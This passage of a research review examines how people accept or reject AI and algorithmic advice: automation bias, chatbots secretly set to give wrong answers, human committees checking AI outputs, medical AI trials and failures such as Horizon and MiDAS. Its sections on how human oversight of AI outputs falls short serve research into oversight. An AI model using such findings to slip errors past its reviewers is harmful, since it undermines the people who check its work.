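|---|---|---|
| What participants did | Chose once between the model's forecasts and a person's | Revised an estimate after seeing advice |
| Had they seen the algorithm err? | Yes, in the groups that mostly rejected it | No |
| Alternative to the algorithm | Usually their own forecasts | The same advice, attributed to people |
| Result | Most rejected the algorithm after seeing it err | They moved further towards the algorithm's advice |

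### What reconciles the two findings

Logg's participants never learned whether the algorithm was right. Neither did Dietvorst's control group, most of whom chose the model, so the two sets of results are consistent for people who have not seen an algorithm's errors. Anyone who watches a forecasting model for long will see it make errors, because nobody can predict a student's career exactly. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in the model after seeing it make fairly small errors, but did not consistently lose confidence in a person who made larger ones.

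The studies also differed in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. In one of Logg's experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own instead of another person's. In most of Dietvorst's experiments, the alternative was the participant's own forecast, so people may have rejected the model partly because they were overconfident, which would have made them reject a human adviser too. But in one experiment, some participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Those who had seen the model err still tended to avoid it, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

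Logg's participants may also have relied too little on the algorithm. A weight of 0.45 means that they moved slightly less than halfway from their first guess to the advice. If the algorithm was more accurate than they were, they would have done better to move further. Even people who prefer algorithms to human advisers may therefore give both too little weight.

Expertise makes people less receptive to advice, which helps them only if they can tell when the advice is wrong. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to national security professionals, who relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did. They also discounted advice from people. This made their forecasts less accurate, because the advice was good. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than inexperienced ones and did about as well as them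 when the suggestions were right.

People's reactions also depend on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as financial advice. This is hard to reconcile with Logg's result on romantic attraction, which few people would call objective. Perhaps the results differ because Logg's participants were forecasting a number for someone else, which may feel more like calculation than choosing a partner does.

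People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that far more participants chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice in the same experiment. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then saw the opinion of an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether this advice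 was right.

On the easier images with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The researchers counted correct advice as rejected in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

That conclusion depends heavily on how Kahn and colleagues defined following advice, which was switching to it. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept his answer therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. The number of trials supports this reading. The percentages for cadets are shares of 516 trials, which is about how many easy trials with AI advice there should have been, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet.

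A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would never have a reason to change his answer. If half of the advice were right, he would score 0% for automation bias and 50% for algorithm aversion. The real cadets got 77% of the practice images right, so in many of the trials counted as algorithm aversion they had probably agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Reliance on correct advice, as defined earlier, avoids this problem because it excludes trials in which the person was already right.

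The same way of counting makes the acceptance of wrong advice look rarer than it was, because the totals behind the 3.9% and 9.0% include trials with right advice. In the trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Even these figures seem to include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. If so, the share of right answers that people gave up must have been higher.

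By either count, the public followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public.

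Members of the public got 52% of the practice images right, little better than guessing. Some may not have understood the task or tried hard. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching to the AI's answer, so part of the difference may come from skill or effort. The researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, but each person had only five practice images, too few to measure skill well.

Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, so this experiment gives little support to either aversion or appreciation in the strict sense. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. The young people in the public sample hardly reacted to this difference. Favouring a well-tested system is generally sensible, but in this experiment the "tested"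 advice was no more likely to be right.

### Chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose

People usually choose when to consult a chatbot, but participants in most of the experiments above saw advice whether they wanted it or not. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

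In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, and to briefly explain each answer.

| | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
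| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure excludes problems on which people did not consult it. Counting those problems, people asked for and followed wrong advice on about 42 of every 100 problems for which the chatbot was set to be wrong.

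Many of those 42 answers would have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot made the same mistake that people tend to make on their own. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't consult it, people would otherwise have answered correctly in only about a third of the cases where they followed its wrong answer.

The chatbot was right about half the time. People with access to it solved about 51% of problems correctly, compared with 46% for those without it. If people used the chatbot the same way however reliable it was, it would help them as long as it was right on more than about 36% of problems. But people with the chatbot were more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence was not significantly lower when they had worked on more problems with a faulty chatbot.

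Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They regard it as broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning altogether. Their figures show that people followed wrong answers but don't measure how much thought people gave those answers first. Someone might read the chatbot's explanation carefully and find it convincing, especially when it supports the answer that already seemed right.

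In a second study, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit made them less accurate, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time did (72.3% versus 74.6%).

In a third study, with 450 people, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Since they received both money and feedback, the study can't show which of the two helped.

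Participants given money and feedback rejected wrong advice more often, but it still lowered their accuracy more than the control group's. Each participant also solved one problem without the chatbot, and 64.2% of those with money and feedback got it right, compared with 42.4% of the control group. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 45.5% in the first group and 30.7% in the control group, about 19 and 12 percentage points lower than without the chatbot. The drop was larger in the first group because its members would have solved more of the problems correctly on their own.

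This study seems to conflict with Dietvorst's. Feedback repeatedly exposed the chatbot's errors, but people who consulted it still followed nearly all of its right answers. This may be because Dietvorst's participants had to accept or reject the model for a whole series of forecasts, while Shaw and Nave's could read each answer with its explanation and decide each time. The rates also cover only the problems on which people consulted the chatbot, so they would not show whether some people had stopped using it.

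### The readiness to say "I don't know"

Most experiments on advice require participants to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. Few people write about such details online, so a language model trained mostly on internet text tends to produce a made-up answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

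In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers in place of a live model, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Three later experiments added payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the second of these, in which a reminder of the payments appeared with every question. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

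| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When no money was at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and the other 17 from people who would otherwise have answered correctly. An experiment that required everyone to answer would have missed most of this increase.

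Having money at stake led people to consult the AI less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and to decline to answer somewhat more often, but they still answered far more often than was in their interest. At the rates in the table, someone with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

In another experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 30 among people without the AI and 76 among those with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people who saw it declined to answer only 1% of the questions when no money was at stake. The effect therefore occurred even when people didn't have to ask for the advice.

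Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the change can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought the answer was more than 50% likely to be right, and a person who had found chatbots reliable on other subjects might well have thought so. As with the heart-sound AI described earlier, the experiment shows what people do when they have false beliefs about a machine, but not that they would ignore its unreliability if they knew about it.

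The study also does not show what would happen with an AI that is usually right, which the researchers say nobody has tested. People who answered instead of declining would then often be right. The researchers also tried the questions on some newer models, including GPT-5.5. They all failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but often answered the others correctly.

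### Effort and attitudes

People may accept a wrong suggestion simply because rejecting it is more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a data-annotation task. Participants who had to correct the suggestions they marked as wrong were more likely to let errors through than those who only had to mark them. The prescribing software in the opening example also makes rejection more work, because a doctor can remove a medicine at once but has to type a reason to overrule an alert. In such a system, a low rate of overrides may reflect the effort of overriding as much as trust in the machine.

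Whether it is rational to avoid the work of correcting a machine's mistakes depends on the consequences of an error for the person reviewing its advice. A paid annotator may lose nothing by accepting a mistake and saves time by doing so, while the employer who needs accurate data bears the loss.

Beck and colleagues also found that people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more of its errors, and that sceptical people were more accurate. Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the West Point study, however, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. None of these studies assigned attitudes at random, so something else about trusting people, such as less practice at the task, could explain the link in the first two.

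A good opinion of an adviser does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a charitable donation decision with real money after discussing it with a chatbot, another person, or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Because human advice had no detectable effect either, the experiment doesn't show which adviser people would follow more readily on a decision that advice could sway. It does show that trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

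### Conditions that affect acceptance

The evidence is strongest where researchers randomly assigned conditions and got the same result more than once. Comparisons between kinds of people are weaker evidence because the groups may also differ in other ways.

| Condition | Effect on acceptance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People have seen the machine err | Lowers it when they must accept or reject the machine for a whole series of cases | Strong for forecasting; people with feedback on each answer still followed most of a chatbot's right answers |
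| The alternative is their own judgement | Lowers it, compared with a choice between the machine and another person | Moderate; randomised, but mainly from Logg and colleagues |
| The advice carries an algorithm's label instead of a person's | Raises it for numerical estimates by lay people | Mixed; several experiments by Logg and colleagues, but no significant difference in the West Point study |
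| The task seems subjective | Lowers it | Moderate; the result on romantic attraction points the other way |
| People have expertise in the task | Lowers it, sometimes for right advice as well as wrong | Moderate; comparisons between different people |
| People can adjust the output | Raises it | Moderate; randomised experiments on forecasting |
| People read that the system is well tested | Raised it among cadets but not among young members of the public | Weak; one comparison of two very different groups |
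| People have little time | No clear effect on how often they followed a chatbot's wrong answers | Weak; one experiment |
| People earn money for accuracy and get feedback | Lowers it for wrong answers and slightly raises it for right ones | Moderate; one randomised experiment, with some support from Marcoccia and colleagues, who used money alone |
| Correcting the machine takes extra work | Raises it for wrong suggestions | Moderate; one large randomised experiment |
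| People trust AI in general | Raises it for wrong answers | Mixed; correlations in two studies but not in the West Point study |

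## Whether people and machines together beat the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments across many fields to test whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

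Each result is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between participants. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 would be a loss of about 2 percentage points.

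| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

One set of experiments in the review, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both a loss and a gain with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro's group suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising which of the AI's answers to trust. Another, simpler reason may be that someone much weaker than the AI who adopts most, but not all, of its corrections will improve a lot and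 still fall short of it.

Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that in creative work the AI can fill in the routine parts while the person supplies the ideas. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then chooses between their answers. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was also not statistically significant.

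### Later reviews

Most of these experiments used AI that classified or predicted things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents find and read the papers and extract the figures, and the analysis updates automatically as new studies appear. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

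The second figure is much less reliable than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for the AI alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. The agents may also have made unnoticed mistakes, since the researchers' own final checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies, on different kinds of AI, showed the same pattern.

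In the new review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and because the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests.

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic, because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. A typical experiment had 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

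Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results and found the clearest difference between having and not having feedback where the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). With explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but this estimate rests on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment varied feedback at random, so the difference may have other causes. Such feedback would be hard to provide for doctors, who often never learn whether a diagnosis was right.

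### Radiologists who misjudged what the AI added

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied why professionals can fail to benefit from a machine more accurate than they are. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The reference answer combined the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists.

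The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The radiologists therefore had useful information to add, as complementarity requires, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. Seeing a prediction improved their performance when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues find that two mistakes together best explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence although both were based on the same X-ray.

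Suppose a patient is as likely to be ill as healthy before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in ill patients, which makes the odds of illness 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The AI also reports 75%, because it has detected the same shadow. Its report gives her no new evidence, so she should stay at 75%. If she counts it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%.

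If she also gives the AI half the weight it deserves, she multiplies the odds by √3 instead and reaches 84%, which is closer to the truth in this case. But if the AI had detected something she had missed, 90% would have been right and 84% too low. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would only reduce the AI's benefit. Treating shared evidence as independent, however, can make a radiologist less accurate than she was without the AI.

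The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is not what one would expect from automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment with AI recommendations, also finds underweighting.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given how the radiologists actually behaved. In most cases it was best to leave the decision to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, it would have been best to show them the prediction in many more cases.

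### Doctors with GPT-4, and later trials

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one, and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored all of this.

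The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Doctors earned points for listing evidence, so the scores are not shares of correct diagnoses, and a chatbot that lists everything may score well partly because it is thorough. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 doctors had used the chatbot at most once before. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure why the doctors fell short of the model. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression.

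Several later trials found larger gains. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 Chinese orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 written cases, first alone and then with suggestions from a language model.

| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Li and colleagues, 27 mid-career doctors | 42% | 69% | 90% |
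| Li and colleagues, 15 senior doctors | 59% | 83% | 90% |

Both of Li's groups gained about 25 points, but they would have scored higher by copying the model. The formula for assisted accuracy shows that, even if the doctors caught none of the model's errors, the senior group answered wrongly in at least 7% of the cases where the model was right, and the mid-career group in at least 24%. The doctors saw the same cases twice on the same day, and no group repeated them without AI, so a little of the gain may come from a second try.

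Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an AI assistant that listens to consultations and suggests diagnoses in real time. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They gave up to three diagnoses for each patient, and the right one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it.

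The assistant also ran unseen in the background when doctors worked alone, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant by coincidence. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors agreed with it in 38.8% of consultations without seeing it and 55.8% when they saw it. The difference was not statistically significant, but without the background run, a reader might have blamed the assistant for the whole 55.8%. The result calls for some caution because at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

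How the AI presents its advice may matter too. In the experiment with 101 radiologists described earlier, Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone. A bare diagnosis or a list of five possibilities produced no statistically significant gain. Like the family doctors' gain, this is an improvement over unaided people, which is easier to achieve than an improvement over the better of person and machine.

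### Checking the work of AI systems

The largest recent test of complementarity, described earlier, was of people who check AI outputs. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. At least three workers answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The researchers left out tasks that AI already did almost perfectly, so people probably had more to contribute than they would in AI oversight generally.

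| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Unaided committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committees scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but a person who picked the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. People also added more than a second AI model would have. On the questions that the researchers held back for testing, perfect selection between people and either Sonnet or Google's Gemini would have reached 78% to 79%, compared with 74.9% for perfect selection between the two models.

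In one form of assistance, workers saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The table puts the results into the assisted-accuracy formula, with Sonnet's 65.3% as machine-alone accuracy. For workers without help, it gives the catch rate and wrongful override rate that would result if the committee's answer always replaced Sonnet's.

| | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Accuracy |
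|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept Sonnet's answer | 0% | 0% | 65.3% |
| Committees without help | 36.7% | 23.7% | 62.5% |
| Committees that saw candidate answers | 20.6% | 16.4% | 61.7% |

For the second row, the formula gives 0.653 × 0.763 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 0.625. With help, the committees gained about 4.8 points on questions that Sonnet got right and lost about 5.6 on those it got wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. At a catch rate of 20.6%, they would have had to keep wrongful overrides below about 11% to match Sonnet.

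This is not a causal comparison, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and their records do not show that they assigned workers at random.

The assistant was also sometimes worse than the model in the table. On one set of 300 factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when the researchers measured its accuracy, but not when it was helping workers. Committees with help scored 26.3 points lower on those questions than committees without it, a loss of about 79 right answers. The net loss across the whole study was about 32, so the committees with help did slightly better on the other questions.

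A second form of assistance split each question into smaller ones. Gemini suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the worker. Committees with this help were right on 64.5% of the questions, about one percentage point more than Gemini alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They still caught fewer of Gemini's errors than committees without help (21.8% compared with 36.2%). One reason may be that the method left people little to do. On questions about culture, Gemini had already suggested answers to 96% of the smaller questions.

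Errors that people catch on their own but miss with AI help matter most where the AI's mistakes are dangerous. Committees without help judged 89.7% of unsafe robot plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for committees that saw candidate answers and 84.9% for committees that had Gemini split up the question. Both assisted groups did better on safe plans, so an average over all plans would partly hide the decline.

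### Why choosing between two answers added little

An organisation could avoid the problem by collecting the person's answer and the machine's separately and letting a program choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better source.

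The program has to find the 12.7% of questions on which only the committee is right, and confidence is a weak guide to them. When a right answer from Sonnet was paired with a wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the same comparison for the committees, agreement among the workers was higher for the right answer only 64% of the time.

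Suppose a program sends the committee the 30% of questions where Sonnet's confidence is lowest, and Sonnet is right on 45% of those. If committees keep their usual rates, they will be right on about 76% of the questions Sonnet gets right and 37% of those it gets wrong, which comes to 54.5% of the whole group. Overall accuracy would then rise only from 65% to about 68%. People probably also find these questions harder than average, so even that gain may vanish.

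### Dividing the work in breast screening

The Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. In standard European breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, screening 1,000 women takes 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. In the trial, the number of readings fell by 44%.

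The trial randomised more than 105,000 women. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, with a similar rate of false positives. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but an increase of more than about 18% with AI is unlikely.

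The program in Shi's study had to decide which of two conflicting answers to keep, and each wrong choice discarded a right answer. MASAI's AI decided only which images got a second reading, and a radiologist still looked at every image. Sorting the images was also easier. Fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that screening can find, so a second reading of a low-risk image rarely changes anything, and the AI only has to rank most of the cancers near the top. Sonnet was wrong on about a third of its questions, and its confidence only weakly distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones.

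The two studies also used different standards for success. MASAI compared its procedure with reading by two radiologists and had no group in which the AI decided alone. It therefore shows that dividing the work between radiologists and AI can improve on current practice with much less labour, but not that the combination beats the better of the two working alone. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting from the benefit of the marks on the images.

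Sorting can influence the person who gets the case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld some predictions from clinicians diagnosing the causes of respiratory failure. This reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions, apparently because they did not treat a withheld prediction as neutral. A radiologist who knows that the AI has scored a mammogram as low-risk might likewise look less carefully. If that happened in MASAI, it did not produce a clear rise in interval cancers.

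## Human review in deployed systems

Organisations that use a machine in their daily work seldom know which of its outputs are wrong, so they tend to learn of errors through complaints, audits and accidents. Investigations can then reconstruct who saw what and who could have objected. But investigators mostly study systems that failed, so their reports can't show how often human review prevents a failure.

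### Horizon and the missing money

In 1999 the UK Post Office began using Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When a branch held less cash than Horizon's figures implied, the Post Office generally treated the gap as a debt owed by the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. It prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024).

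Sub-postmasters saw the shortfall on their screens but not most of the records that might have explained it. Fujitsu's engineers could see faults in the software and change branch accounts remotely. The Post Office's investigators could have asked Fujitsu for its records. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, so a defendant had to point to a fault that she had little means of finding.

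*Going postal*, in Solicitors Journal, describes the High Court's 2019 finding that Horizon was not robust and did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions, some of them based on guilty pleas, and quashed 39. The Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew.

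An investigator who took a shortfall as proof of theft, without asking whether the software was wrong, was showing automation bias. Automation bias can't explain why the prosecutions went on for so long, because people who defend a machine they know may be wrong are not deferring to it. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found that senior staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the outside firm investigating the complaints. It spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the sub-postmasters' claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

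### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraudulent benefit claims. The state designed it to run without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so that weeks without work looked like paid weeks. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and recorded fraud if no answer came in time.

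The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review published in December 2016 found 93% of the fraud findings made by the computer to be wrong. This is the share of MiDAS's accusations that were false, not its error rate over all claims. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure, 92%, but this is the share of appealed fraud findings that did not stand.

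Robert Charette reported the results of the agency's fuller 2017 review in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of the 40,195 findings that the program made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 with some human involvement. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of review. But the 44% error rate does show that human involvement didn't reliably prevent false accusations.

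Automation bias can't have misled officials in the fully automated cases, because no official looked at the evidence. The accused were best placed to spot the mistake, but the state auditor found that the agency had not notified them properly in 2014, and many could not appeal in time. Michigan paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, and an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting him, but nobody was hurt.

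The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the software's criteria for that class were too broad. The crew interrogated the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

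The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed to base rates in its 2005 report. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged only a handful of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Even a very low rate of false alarms could therefore kill friendly crews. The board recommended giving operators more control.

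| | Horizon | MiDAS | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to the machine | Investigators treated shortfalls as theft | None by a reviewer in the fully automated cases | The crew had learned to trust the classification |
| Bad data or software | Faults created false shortfalls | Averaged earnings; silence counted against the claimant | Broad criteria and a silent transponder |
| Institutional pressure | The Post Office defended its system and its earlier prosecutions | Fraud penalties went into the agency's own fund | Doctrine favoured firing early |
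| Means of objecting | Defendants lacked the records they needed | Many people did not learn of the accusation in time | Headquarters had a wider view but no direct data link to the battery |

A more sceptical reviewer could have prevented many of the false accusations in Michigan, where a telephone call might have settled a case. Such a reviewer might not have saved the Tornado, because the only quick check available gave a wrong result that agreed with the machine's. At the Post Office, a sceptical investigator would have faced an organisation determined to defend the software.

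### What an override rate can show

When staff review a machine's output, an agency may cite the share they override as evidence about the system. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to official figures publicised by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon.

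That figure would fit a program that was wrong in 0.58% of cases and staff who corrected every mistake, or a program that was wrong in 30% of cases and staff who corrected fewer than 2% of its mistakes. Critics said that staff lacked time and feared having to justify changes to their supervisors, which makes the second explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Staff could also alter the answers they typed in until the program produced the profile they wanted, which would not count as an override.

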